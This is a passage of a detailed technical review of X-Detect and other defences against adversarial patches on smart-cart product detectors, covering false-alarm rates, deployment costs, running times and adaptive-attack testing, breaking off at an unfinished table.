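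SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a separate segmentation network to outline patches and then erases them. It was designed for hiding attacks and does not raise an alarm, so Hofman and colleagues ran the target detector before and after the erasing and counted a change of label as an alarm. For the cart, they also trained the segmentation network further on patches made from Superstore pictures with the same two attack methods as in the test.

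The retrained Ad-YOLO detectors recognised 98% of patches similar to their training patches, but caught only 10% to 13% of the attacks in the cart. Hofman and colleagues attribute this to the training, since a system that has learned from some patches does badly on others. *PAD* (2024) supports this explanation, having found that SAC does best against noise-like patches, the kind its network had trained on. Still, the fall from 98% to 13% is very steep for patches that came from the same methods. An equally plausible explanation is that the training set was too small or too uniform, in which case a more varied one would have helped.

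SAC does little better than guessing. In the white-box test it flagged 40% of attacked videos and 32% of clean ones, and in the gray-box test it flagged slightly more clean videos than attacked ones. A likely cause is that a colourful label can look like a patch. Once SAC has erased part of a label, the detector may well classify the product differently.

According to the text, SAC tied for the best result on clean videos, but in the table it passed 68% of them in the white-box test, while Ad-YOLO passed all of them. The two names are probably swapped in the text, and the journal version has the same wording. This doesn't change the ranking, since both systems caught fewer than half of the attacks.

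So X-Detect clearly beats these two versions of the older defences on this cart. This result is weaker evidence of how well the older defences do the job they were built for, which the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests directly.

### Everyday photographs

For the second test, Hofman and colleagues took photographs from COCO, which has 80 object classes. They used 100 pictures to compute two patches, one meant to produce the label "banana" and the other "apple". They pasted these, at 120 × 120 pixels, onto 100 other photographs of bananas, apples, oranges and pizzas, never putting a patch on the fruit whose label it was meant to produce. The test set was those 100 patched pictures and their clean originals.

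The patches fooled the white-box detector in 95% of the pictures. They fooled other versions of Faster R-CNN in 35%, and Cascade R-CNN and Grid R-CNN in 52%. The alarms ranked much as they had in the cart, with the extraction check catching the most attacks and the two-stage rule wrongly flagging the fewest clean pictures.

For the 2024 journal version, Hofman and colleagues added a newer detector, YOLOv8, and the average success rate of the model-agnostic attacks fell from 52% to 38%. If the results for the other two detectors stayed the same, the attacks' success rate against YOLOv8 was about 3 × 38% − 2 × 52% = 10%. That would leave around ten successful attacks for measuring the true positive rate on YOLOv8.

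With YOLOv8 as the target, the false positive rates on clean pictures were much higher than the headline result, so Hofman and colleagues re-examined those rates using 1,648 pictures from PASCAL.

| Clean scenes | Extraction check | Scene-processing check | Summed-probability rule | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, white-box detector | 30% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| COCO, YOLOv8 | 15% | 25% | 15% | 6% |
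| PASCAL, YOLOv8 | 5.7% | 32% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

The journal version presents the PASCAL figures as further evidence that X-Detect avoids false alarms. Three of the four false-alarm rates are lower than on COCO, but none is zero, and the scene-processing check did worse there, flagging nearly a third of the clean PASCAL pictures.

In the cart, the extraction check caused most of the false alarms, as one would expect from the way it works, but with YOLOv8 and photographs, the scene-processing check caused more. The finding that extraction catches more patches and scene processing raises fewer false alarms is therefore specific to one cart and a handful of detectors, and a store that installs another detector would have to measure both checks again. The summed-probability rule, which worked very well in the cart, did hardly better than the extraction check alone on either photo collection.

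#### Two problems with the PASCAL figures

Before the PASCAL test, Hofman and colleagues removed every picture that YOLOv8 had labelled wrongly. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate the errors of the checks. In use, though, the detector's own mistakes set off the alarm too. Suppose YOLOv8 mislabels 5% of pictures and the extraction check is as accurate on those as on the rest. The share of clean pictures flagged by the extraction check is then

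$$0.95 \times 5.7\% + 0.05 \times 94.3\% \approx 10\%$$

which is nearly double the published figure. Pictures that confuse a detector are probably also harder for the checks, so the filter is likely to have removed some of their errors as well.

The 5.7% error rate also looks too low. With YOLOv8's mistakes filtered out, the extraction check must have assigned the right class to 94.3% of the pictures. SIFT is good at matching two images of the same printed label, but two different dogs or cars share no printed label, and there is no obvious reason why their keypoints should match. Yet the check made errors on 30% of clean videos in the cart, where the products were identical to the prototypes, and on only 5.7% of photographs, where the objects just belonged to the same category.

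Motion blur and awkward angles in the cart may explain part of this. The extraction check may also have had fewer classes to choose from in the photo test than the 80 in COCO. Neither seems quite enough to explain it, so the check's PASCAL result deserves some suspicion until someone reruns the published code.

#### Degraded pictures

Hofman and colleagues also degraded the COCO pictures in steps until YOLOv8 got more than 70% of the clean ones wrong. At each step they kept only the clean pictures that YOLOv8 still labelled correctly. They added the patch after degrading the picture, so the patch stayed sharp.

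False positive rates rose in all four configurations, to at most 33%. The true positive rate of the extraction check also rose, up to 100%, while the others' barely changed. That rise only reflects more wrong names, so it isn't an improvement.

The pictures that remain at the last step are the easy ones, so a maximum of 33% is less reassuring than it sounds, even though the scene-processing check had started at 25%. There can't be many more than 30 of these pictures, and if patches fooled YOLOv8 in only about ten of the original pictures, the true positive rates at the end are based on very few cases. The test also doesn't imitate a camera in a dim shop, which would blur the patch along with the product.

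### Do the two checks fail on the same scenes?

If the two checks' alarms are independent, the two-stage rule's alarm rate should be the product of theirs. Even without that assumption, two checks with alarm rates $a$ and $b$ can both go off only on a share of scenes between

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b)$$

The published rates can be checked against both.

| Scenes | Extraction × scene processing | Product | Reported for the two-stage rule | Possible range |
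|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, white-box, attacked | 98% × 89% | 87% | 88% | 87–89% |
| Cart, model-agnostic, attacked | 95% × 77% | 73% | 75% | 72–77% |
| Cart, white-box, clean | 30% × 7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0–7% |
| Cart, model-agnostic, clean | 31% × 7% | 2.2% | 2% | 0–7% |
| COCO, YOLOv8, clean | 15% × 25% | 3.8% | 6% | 0–15% |
| PASCAL, YOLOv8, clean | 5.7% × 32% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0–5.7% |

The close match on attacked scenes, 87% against 88%, is almost no evidence that the two checks are independent. Because one check catches 98% of attacks, the result could only have fallen between 87% and 89%.

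Only the results on clean scenes can be used to test whether the two checks err independently. If they did, both would be wrong on about 30 PASCAL pictures, but the reported rate corresponds to about 43. That gap is nearly three standard deviations, too large to put down to chance. The extraction check erred on about 8% of the PASCAL pictures where the scene-processing check erred, and on about 4.5% of the others. COCO shows the same tendency, with six pictures instead of roughly four, but on a set of 100 pictures independent checks would produce six or more about 13% of the time.

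This is what one would expect if some photographs, like the badly lit bottle, are hard for both checks.

In the white-box cart test, by contrast, the checks seem to have failed on different videos. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 36 of 1,700 clean videos, but there were no such double errors.

With only 20 products, the lack of overlap could be luck. Errors of this kind tend to recur on the same products, because a plain carton is hard to match every time it goes into the cart. Suppose the extraction check always fails on six products, which gives it a false positive rate of 30%, and nearly all the errors of the scene-processing check come from one product. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, the chance that this product is not among the six is 14/20, or 70%, so zero overlap would be the most likely outcome. A shop with thousands of products would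 almost certainly have some on which both checks fail, and customers who buy those would set off the alarm repeatedly.

Multiplying the two false positive rates gives a rough estimate for planning, but it is probably somewhat too low, because the result was about 1.4 times the product on PASCAL and 1.6 times on COCO.

### How much 1,700 videos can prove

The number 1,700 makes the cart test sound more precise than it is. There were 17 patches, so each appears in about 100 videos, and videos of the same patch resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

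$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of videos, $m$ the number per patch and $\rho$ the correlation between results for the same patch. Nobody has published $\rho$ for this test. If it were 0.2, the 1,700 videos would carry as much information as 82 independent ones. If each patch were always caught or always missed, they would carry as much as 17.

A thief's chances also depend on whether some patches get through more often than others. The summed-probability rule missed 8% of white-box attacks. The results tables don't separate the patches, so those misses could be scattered over all of them, or one patch in 17 (5.9%) could get through every time and account for most of the misses.

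Hofman and colleagues argue that because thieves steal more than one item, the chance of exposing them grows "exponentially". This is right if the misses are independent. The two-stage rule misses 25% of model-agnostic attacks, so a thief with three patched bottles would then escape with probability $0.25^3$, under 2%. But if the rule consistently misses particular patches, a thief who has found one of them can use it on three items with no more risk than on one, and can share it with other thieves.

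The false positive rate has the same weakness, because the clean videos show only 20 products. If they cover the products evenly, there are 85 videos of each, and the 85th video of the same milk carton adds little information. A supermarket needs to know how often false alarms occur on products outside these 20.

*APRICOT* contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, with natural variation in distance, lighting and angle. It can't replace the cart videos because it was made for detectors of everyday objects, but it varies the surroundings, which the cart test holds fixed.

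### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the cart test or compared X-Detect with another defence. By March 2026 the citation database Scopus listed three works citing the journal article by Hofman and colleagues, so an overlooked replication is unlikely.

Several of the same researchers used the Superstore set again in *DiL* (Giloni, Hofman and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a score for scenes in which a detector may have missed something. A saliency map shows where the detector's inner layers respond as if to an object, and the score is the share of that response outside the boxes the detector finally reports. On Superstore, the average score was 0.09 for clean pictures and 0.63 for 100 pictures with hiding patches. X-Detect appears in the supplement only as a row in a checklist of features. A direct comparison would have been difficult because the new score, like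 DetectorGuard, gives little signal when only the label is wrong.

In a test reported in the supplement, Giloni and colleagues computed a hiding patch against Faster R-CNN and tried it on three families of detectors. It worked in 72% of pictures on two-stage detectors like Faster R-CNN, 75% on multi-stage ones such as Cascade R-CNN, and only 16% on one-stage ones such as YOLO. Two of the three "model-agnostic" detectors in the cart test were Cascade models, which are close relatives of the white-box target. The 28% success rate may therefore overstate what a thief could achieve against a cart that runs an unrelated detector.

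An experiment in South Korea suggests the same. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, built a shelf with a camera above real snacks and model fruit, and attacked YOLOv5 with printed patches. The patches hid snacks in 69.1% of video frames and fruit in 77.6%. They changed the label of snacks in 10.1% of frames and of fruit in 10.2%, even though these were white-box attacks.

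That is far below the 80% in the cart, but the two were measured differently. Na and colleagues counted single frames and required one particular wrong label, while the cart test counted videos and in some cases accepted any of a group of cheap products. Choosing a patch size that had already worked also raised the cart figure. Some labels are also much easier to produce than others. The most vulnerable target reached 59.3% in digital tests, so a thief who can choose among many cheap products would do better than the average.

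When the attacker had access only to a different detector, relabelling succeeded about 1% of the time or less in digital tests. The success rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.4% when the attacker first queried the store's detector repeatedly and trained a copy on its outputs.

The failed attacks are perhaps the most useful result for anyone building an extraction check. In most of the relabelling trials, Na and colleagues saw the number of frames with any detection fall sharply. The patch often kept the snack from being detected at all instead of making the detector label it as another snack. In a cart that would also be theft, since a product the detector misses isn't billed. The X-Detect tests left out such cases.

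Hofman and colleagues have published their code, pictures and videos, so another group could count the misses for each patch and the false alarms for each product without building a cart.

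## Estimating false alarms and computing time in use

Half of the videos in the cart test showed an attack. In a shop, hardly any items will carry a patch, so most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate looks low. As an illustration, suppose that customers of a supermarket chain put 100,000 items into smart carts in a day, and that 10 of those items carry a patch that fools the detector. Both numbers are invented. With $b$ for the share of items under attack, here 0.0001, the share of alarms that are real is

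$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot b}{\text{TPR} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)}$$

The table applies this to rates from the cart test. For the two combined rules, it uses rates from the tests with the model-agnostic attacker, because the tests with the other attackers produced no false alarms.

| Configuration | TPR / FPR | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
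|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction check alone | 98% / 30% | 9.8 | about 30,000 | 1 in 3,062 |
| Scene-processing check alone | 89% / 7% | 8.9 | about 7,000 | 1 in 787 |
| Summed-probability rule | 85% / 4% | 8.5 | about 4,000 | 1 in 472 |
| Two-stage rule | 75% / 2% | 7.5 | about 2,000 | 1 in 268 |

The extraction check would catch nearly every thief, but staff would have to check about 3,000 alarms to find each one. The two-stage rule is much better, but it would still flag hundreds of honest customers for every thief. If a customer buys 20 items and the errors are independent, a 2% false positive rate per item gives a $1 - 0.98^{20} = 33\%$ chance of at least one false alarm per shopping trip.

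Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for programs that detect computer break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1%, with a rare exception at 0.1%. The two-stage rule's 2% is typical by that standard.

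Even people who know about the base-rate problem can underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands, which its developers tested on live data from many clients. It raised far more false alarms than they had expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate. They warn that so many false alarms hide the real ones from analysts, and that tuning the detector to raise fewer risks missing more attacks.

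*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) distinguishes between reporting an unsuitable measure and misreading a suitable one. The second mistake is easy to make with the cart results. The false positive rate of 2% fairly describes how the two-stage rule did on clean videos, but it is high for a shop. For half of the alarms to be real when the rule catches 75% of attacks, the rate would have to be about 0.0075%, or seven or eight false alarms a day.

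### What no false alarms in 1,700 videos can prove

The two combined rules raised no false alarms at all on the 1,700 clean videos in the white-box test. That still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the videos are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is $(1-p)^{1700}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1700} \approx 0.18\%$$

At 95% confidence, then, the true rate could be as high as 0.18%, which means some 176 false alarms a day. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.)

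The videos aren't independent because they show only 20 products, each probably about 85 times. The earlier correction for related videos works for products as well as for patches.

| How alike are videos of one product? | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the rate | False alarms a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more alike than any others | 1,700 | 0.18% | 176 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 96 | 3.1% | about 3,100 |
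| Every video of a product gives the same result | 20 | 13.9% | about 13,900 |

The last row is an extreme case, but it could happen. If a plain carton always fails and an ornate bottle never does, the test amounts to only 20 trials, one per product, and 20 successes can't rule out that one product in eight fails.

To support a false alarm rate of 0.0075%, the program would have to process about 40,000 independent clean items without a false alarm. That is impractical with staged videos but easy in a working chain, where customers buy that many items in less than half a day. The program could run for a few weeks, recording its alarms without showing them to anyone. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the recorded alarms will be false, so counting them gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Such a trial also covers products in proportion to how often people buy them, which staged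 videos are unlikely to do.

### Choosing an operating point

How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let $A$ be the number of successful attacks in a day and $N$ the number of clean items. A missed theft costs the store $L$, and a manual check costs $K$. A share $w$ of false alarms ends in a wrongful accusation, which costs $D$ in lost custom and reputation. The daily cost is then

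$$A(1-\text{TPR})\,L \; + \; A \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot K \; + \; N \cdot \text{FPR} \cdot (K + wD)$$

Suppose $L$ is \$20 (the price of the wine less the price of the milk), $K$ is \$0.50, $D$ is \$200, and one false alarm in a hundred leads to an accusation. Each false alarm then costs \$2.50 on average. Without any defence, the chain loses \$200 a day to the ten thefts. It loses about \$5,050 a day with the two-stage rule and about \$75,000 a day with the extraction check alone.

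An alarm pays for itself only if

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}} < \frac{A}{N} \cdot \frac{L - K}{K + wD}$$

At these prices, a rule that catches 75% of attacks has to keep its false positive rate under about 0.06%, or 58 false alarms a day. Testing on the 1,700 clean videos could not have established a rate that low either, even if the videos had been independent.

This casts doubt on Hofman and colleagues' suggestion that a company that puts revenue above everything else use the extraction check alone or the summed-probability rule. The extraction check would save this chain \$196 a day and raise 30,000 alarms. Even if each alarm cost one cent and nobody was accused, the chain would lose money. A store would need far more thefts or a far better classifier for the extra detections to be worthwhile.

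The most direct way to adjust the balance between false alarms and missed attacks is to require a minimum margin before the summed-probability rule raises an alarm. The designer records the margin for many clean and attacked scenes, calculates both error rates at each possible minimum, and puts them into the cost formula. The rates in this table are invented, except those in the row with no minimum.

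| Minimum margin | TPR | FPR | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 4% | \$10,033 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1% | \$2,544 |
| 0.4 | 65% | 0.1% | \$323 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.01% | \$147 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.001% | \$173 |
| no alarm system | 0% | 0% | \$200 |

The cheapest setting misses six thefts out of ten. Few designers would choose it based on detection rates, and in a paper it would look like a failure. The designer should then measure the chosen setting again on new scenes, because the setting that does best on one sample usually does so partly by luck.

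The best setting also depends on the number of thieves. If a working pattern spreads online, ten thefts a day could become hundreds. At the prices above, the two-stage rule pays for itself once there are about 340 successful attacks a day, so a store should be able to lower the minimum margin quickly.

A cheaper response to an alarm helps as much as a better classifier. If the cart only asks the customer to scan the barcode, and each false alarm then costs the store 10 cents, the break-even false positive rate rises to about 1.5%, close to the 2% in the cart test. This works only if the thief can't scan a milk carton instead. The store could also consider each alarm's price gap and send someone to look only when the possible loss, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the cost of looking.

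### Errors that accuracy scores hide

X-Detect's false alarms are at least visible, because someone has to deal with them. Many other defences erase whatever they classify as a patch and pass the picture on, so nobody may notice when they erase something else. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures in which such defences have removed people's faces and shop windows. The detector still finds the pedestrians, so its accuracy score barely changes.

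Six proposed measures compare a defence's mask, the area it would erase, with the real patch. In the example column, the patch has 3,600 pixels and the mask has 5,000, of which 3,000 lie on the patch.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive pixel ratio | share of all masked pixels that lie outside a patch | 2,000/5,000 = 40% |
| False positive image ratio | share of images in which wrongly masked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly masked ones | this image counts, since 2,000 > 300 |
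| Patch recall | share of patches that the mask covers at least half of | this patch counts as found |
| Recalled mIoA | average coverage of the patches found | 3,000/3,600 = 83% |
| mIoU | overlap divided by the combined area, averaged over images | 3,000/5,600 = 54% |
| mPrecision | share of the mask that lies on a patch, averaged over images | 3,000/5,000 = 60% |

The recall measure comes from *PAD*, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, who acknowledged that a defence could score well by masking as much of the picture as possible. The other measures show when a defence masks too much. Dividing by the number of masked pixels instead of all pixels also prevents a bad mask from scoring well just because the picture is large.

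#### SATED

Jing and colleagues believe that most of these errors happen because the defences don't interpret what a picture shows. Their defence, SATED, needs no training on patches. It uses a multimodal language model, which takes both pictures and text.

1. The prompt describes a typical patch to the model (Qwen2.5-VL): it covers a limited area, it is there to mislead, and its content and style don't fit the scene.
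2. The model scans the whole picture for candidates.
3. For each candidate, the model considers whether it has some connection with its surroundings. If so, the model reconsiders whether it is a patch at all.
4. The model writes an explanation, gives a box and a point for each remaining patch, and writes an instruction for repairing the picture.
5. SAM 2, a newer version of Segment Anything, turns the boxes and points into exact outlines, and an image generator fills them in.

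The main comparison used the INRIA photographs of pedestrians. These are the results for a patch that looks like a flower.

| Defence | False positive pixel ratio | False positive image ratio | Patch recall | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.44% | 5.90% | 4.11% | 3.26% |
| Jedi (looks for unusually high entropy) | 80.06% | 14.58% | 5.19% | 1.64% |
| PAD | 61.53% | 87.50% | 55.19% | 27.89% |
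| NutNet (looks for areas that a network reconstructs badly) | 63.61% | 99.65% | 85.42% | 37.74% |
| SATED | 1.35% | 1.04% | 84.82% | 83.77% |

NutNet finds slightly more of the patches than SATED, but it also masks a noticeable area outside them in nearly every picture. The usual test on clean pictures would have missed this, because Faster R-CNN scored 97.0% with NutNet and 97.1% without it. SAC's low false positive figures mean little because it hardly masks anything.

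Removing the third step of SATED's prompt raised the share of images with noticeable errors from 0.35% to 1.74% for one patch but left it at 2.08% for another. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, SATED cut the attacks' success rate from 7.97% to 2.25%. In 89.1% of those photographs, at most 1% of SATED's mask lay outside the patch.

SATED's figures can't be used to estimate false alarms in a shop, because these pictures all contain patches. Even if the 1.04% rate applied, a shop scanning 100,000 items a day would get about 1,000 false alarms. Groceries may also be harder for SATED than street scenes. A flower floating in front of a pedestrian is plainly out of place, but bottles often carry bright promotional stickers, which a language model would have to distinguish from patches.

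Designers of extraction checks can follow this work in measuring errors directly. Final classification accuracy alone would not show how many clean images the check had flagged.

### How long X-Detect's checks take

SATED runs a language model, a segmentation model and an image generator on every picture. Jing and colleagues used two high-end graphics cards and don't report the processing time per picture. X-Detect is lighter. To estimate its running time, let $T_{OD}$ be the time for one run of the target detector, $T_{KNN}$ the time for matching the cut-out object with the prototypes, and $n$ the number of altered copies of the scene. The object extraction model takes about as long as the detector and can run in parallel with it, so it adds no waiting time. Matching can start only once the object has been cut out, so it adds $T_{KNN}$. The scene-processing check adds one detector run for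 each copy.

| Configuration | Added time | With $T_{OD}$ = 50 ms, $T_{KNN}$ = 30 ms, $n$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction check alone | $T_{KNN}$ | 30 ms |
| Scene-processing check alone | $n \, T_{OD}$ | 250 ms |
| Summed-probability rule | $n \, T_{OD} + T_{KNN}$ | 280 ms |

The 50 and 30 milliseconds are assumptions. Hofman and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds per video for X-Detect, slower than Ad-YOLO and SAC, but they don't specify the configuration or the number of frames. If a detector run took 50 ms, 0.4 seconds would allow eight runs, so X-Detect probably checked about one frame per video. Running the scene-processing check on every frame of a two-second clip at 30 frames a second would take around 15 seconds.

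The model omits the time taken by the alterations, which is reasonable for blurring or darkening but doubtful for style transfer, since that usually needs its own neural network. It also omits the time taken to send frames to a server, as the experimental cart did. On the other hand, a graphics card with spare capacity can process five copies as one batch in much less than five times the time it takes to process one.

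#### Running in parallel needs spare hardware

Extraction adds no delay only if it runs on a separate processor or the detector's processor is partly idle. On a card that the detector already keeps busy, the two models slow each other down, and extraction adds about another 50 ms. A server can have a second card, but a small computer clipped to a cart probably can't.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such devices can do. The method looks for statistically odd areas in a picture and smooths them out, running on the ordinary processor so that the graphics processor is left to the main model. For pictures of people, it took 0.33 seconds on a powerful laptop, 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin (a small computer for robots and vehicles) and 1.38 seconds on the cheaper Jetson Orin Nano.

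Using a separate processor didn't eliminate this time. In a classification test on the Orin Nano, PatchBlock needed 0.318 seconds per picture, while the network ResNet-50 needed only 0.072. The network could handle about 14 pictures a second by itself, but PatchBlock can supply only about three unless the processor's cores can work on several pictures at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues group two to four pictures together to reduce the idle time. X-Detect has an advantage because its extraction and detection can both start from the original scene, whereas the main model can't start on a picture until PatchBlock has finished cleaning it.

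Energy also matters if the cart runs on a battery. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that PatchBlock uses 15.83 joules per batch and Jedi uses 48.87. A 50 watt-hour battery, about the capacity of a laptop's, holds 180,000 joules. At one batch a second, PatchBlock alone would drain it in a little over three hours, so a cart should run its checks only when an item goes in.

### Which check should run first?

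Hofman and colleagues like the two-stage rule partly because it takes less time than the summed-probability rule. But the two-stage rule always starts with the scene-processing check, which is the slower step, and only sometimes skips the faster one.

Assume that an alarm requires both checks to disagree with the detector. The order then has no effect on which scenes raise an alarm, only on the time. On clean scenes, with the white-box false positive rates of 7% and 30%, the average added times are

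$$\text{scene processing first: } \; 250 + 0.07 \times 30 \approx 252 \text{ ms}$$

$$\text{extraction first: } \; 30 + 0.30 \times 250 = 105 \text{ ms}$$

The published order saves 28 ms compared with always running both checks, and the reverse order saves 175 ms. On attacked scenes the two orders take about the same time, 277 and 275 ms, because both checks nearly always run. Almost all scenes are clean, so attacked scenes make almost no difference to the average.

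More generally, if the extraction check flags a share $a$ of clean scenes and the scene-processing check a share $s$, running extraction first is faster when

$$\frac{T_{KNN}}{1-a} < \frac{n \, T_{OD}}{1-s}$$

With the figures above, extraction should go first as long as matching takes less than about 188 ms. If the extraction model has to share the detector's card and adds 50 ms, extraction first is still faster, at about 155 ms against 256 ms for scene processing first. A better classifier widens the gap. With the false positive rates from the PASCAL photographs, 5.7% and 32%, extraction first would take 44 ms and scene processing first 260 ms.

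The processing doesn't need to be very fast. The alarm only has to reach someone before the customer leaves the shop, so a server can queue items at busy times. The cost depends on the total computing time. For 100,000 items a day, with one frame each, a single card running both the extraction model and the detector would need a little over four additional hours a day if extraction comes first, or about seven if scene processing comes first.

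### From 20 products to 10,000

Matching could not stay at 30 ms in a real supermarket without changes. X-Detect keeps up to 1,000 keypoints per picture, so comparing a cut-out with one prototype can take $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ descriptor comparisons. With 200 prototypes, the total is up to $2 \times 10^8$. A shop with 10,000 products and ten prototypes of each has 100,000 prototypes, which raises the maximum to $10^{11}$.

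If 200 prototypes take 30 ms and the time grows in proportion, 100,000 take 15 seconds. Matching would exceed the 188 ms limit at about 125 products, and beyond that it would be faster to run the scene-processing check first. Memory use also grows. A descriptor of 128 four-byte numbers takes 512 bytes, so the full collection would need up to 51 gigabytes. Plain packages have fewer keypoints, so the real figures would be lower, but still too high for the simple method to be practical.

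The program can index all the stored descriptors in a search tree and examine only the most promising branches. Lowe's original program stopped after 200 candidates per keypoint. On 100,000 stored keypoints, this was about a hundred times faster than a full search and lost less than 5% of the correct matches. A supermarket would have up to 100 million stored keypoints, so the program would probably need to examine more candidates or lose more correct matches. The index also pools the prototypes of all products, which suits the stricter form of the ratio test that helps with near-identical labels.

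If an embedding network first narrows the choice to five products, as suggested earlier, only 50 prototypes need SIFT matching, however large the catalogue is. That is a quarter of the matching work in the cart experiment. The shortlist adds one run of the network and a quick comparison of embeddings.

**Checking only the claimed product.** If the detector reports milk, the program can compare the cut-out with only the ten pictures of milk and raise an alarm if too few keypoints match. This takes at most $10^7$ comparisons, or about 1.5 ms at the same speed, and adding products doesn't slow it down. The false positive rate also doesn't grow with the catalogue, because the program never compares the cut-out with a new wine that might match better than milk.

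The last remedy takes by far the least computing time, but the program no longer identifies the product. It only checks whether the product resembles what the detector reported. This requires a minimum number of matches for each product, which is hard to set for plain packaging. An employee would see that the bottle doesn't match the milk, but not the lines connecting it to the wine.

A store could search for the right product only after an item fails the check against its claimed product, but this search still needs an index or a shortlist. If 5% of clean items fail and each then takes the full 15 seconds, the average is about 0.75 seconds per item, nearly all of it spent on the items that fail.

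### APEX's running time

APEX is slow compared with these figures. On one NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, Wang and colleagues measured 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per image, depending on the detector and the image collection. That includes repairing the image, which isn't necessary for raising an alarm. Extracting the boxes and locating the patches took 3.62 to 5.98 seconds, which is a fairer comparison with X-Detect's 0.4 seconds per video, though the two systems ran on different hardware and perform different tasks.

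Wang and colleagues also spread the work over several cards. With YOLOv3 and the INRIA photographs, the average time per image fell from 7.39 seconds on one card to 5.09 on two, 2.58 on four and 1.21 on eight. The cards process different images in parallel, so a single image still takes as long as before. Using several cards was also less efficient, taking roughly ten seconds of card time per image instead of seven. Switching off a refinement step in the repair saves another 5% to 10%.

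Running APEX without the repair on all 100,000 items would take between 100 and 166 hours of card time a day, or five to seven cards running around the clock. Running it only on the roughly 2,000 alarms from the two-stage rule would take two to three hours on one card. A slow defence could serve as a third check before an employee approaches a customer, provided that it can tell a patch from an ordinary label. APEX's tests on pictures of people don't establish that it can.

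## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Every detection rate in the cost estimates comes from patches computed to fool the target detector, with no attempt to evade X-Detect. Those rates show how X-Detect would handle a thief who doesn't know about it. But Hofman and colleagues have published their code, so a shop using X-Detect would have to expect that some thieves had read it.

More random trials wouldn't show how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker doesn't choose patterns at random and needs only one that works. To prove the defence secure, the defender would have to show that no pattern works,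 which testing can't do. The best practical evidence is that skilled people have tried hard to defeat the defence and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good their attempt was.

### What a sound test requires

A tester should first write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because a defender can't count on keeping a design secret. They allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't work them out by querying the system. The random noise in the scene-processing check would qualify if the program draws it afresh for every scene, but the prototypes would not, because a thief can buy the same bottle of wine and photograph it from the same angles.

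Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of "very limited utility". That includes even the white-box test in the cart.

A complete system can also withstand a standard attack and still be vulnerable. Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change an error score. The attacker's program changes the pixels slightly in the most useful direction and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A defence can make the gradient useless even though patterns that fool the system still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They then designed attacks to get around it, which defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

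One of those defences randomly resized each picture and added a random border. The strongest attack its developers tried reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack, covering many more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it "may not even converge". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

They list five signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient:

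- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change.
- Random search finds harmful patterns that the gradient-based search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still rely on gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case and that researchers were wrong to treat them as a sufficient test.

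A weak adaptive attack leaves the strength of a defence unknown. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had all tested them with adaptive attacks. This doesn't make the underlying ideas worthless, and the paper includes an explicit warning against that conclusion.

### X-Detect's three adaptive attacks

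Hofman and colleagues tried to defeat their own system, which many developers of defences don't do. They extended one of the two methods used to make the ordinary patches into three new attacks. The first accounted for the keypoint matching, the second for the altered copies of the scene, and the third for both.

None of these attacks found a patch that both fooled the detector and got past the check when X-Detect used its real settings. Hofman and colleagues therefore relaxed the settings, giving the match count less influence and reducing the blur and noise. The attacks then did produce patches. The table shows their results in the cart, with the ordinary white-box test in the top row for comparison.

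| Attack aimed at | Fooled the detector | Extraction check | Scene-processing check | Summed-probability rule | Two-stage rule |
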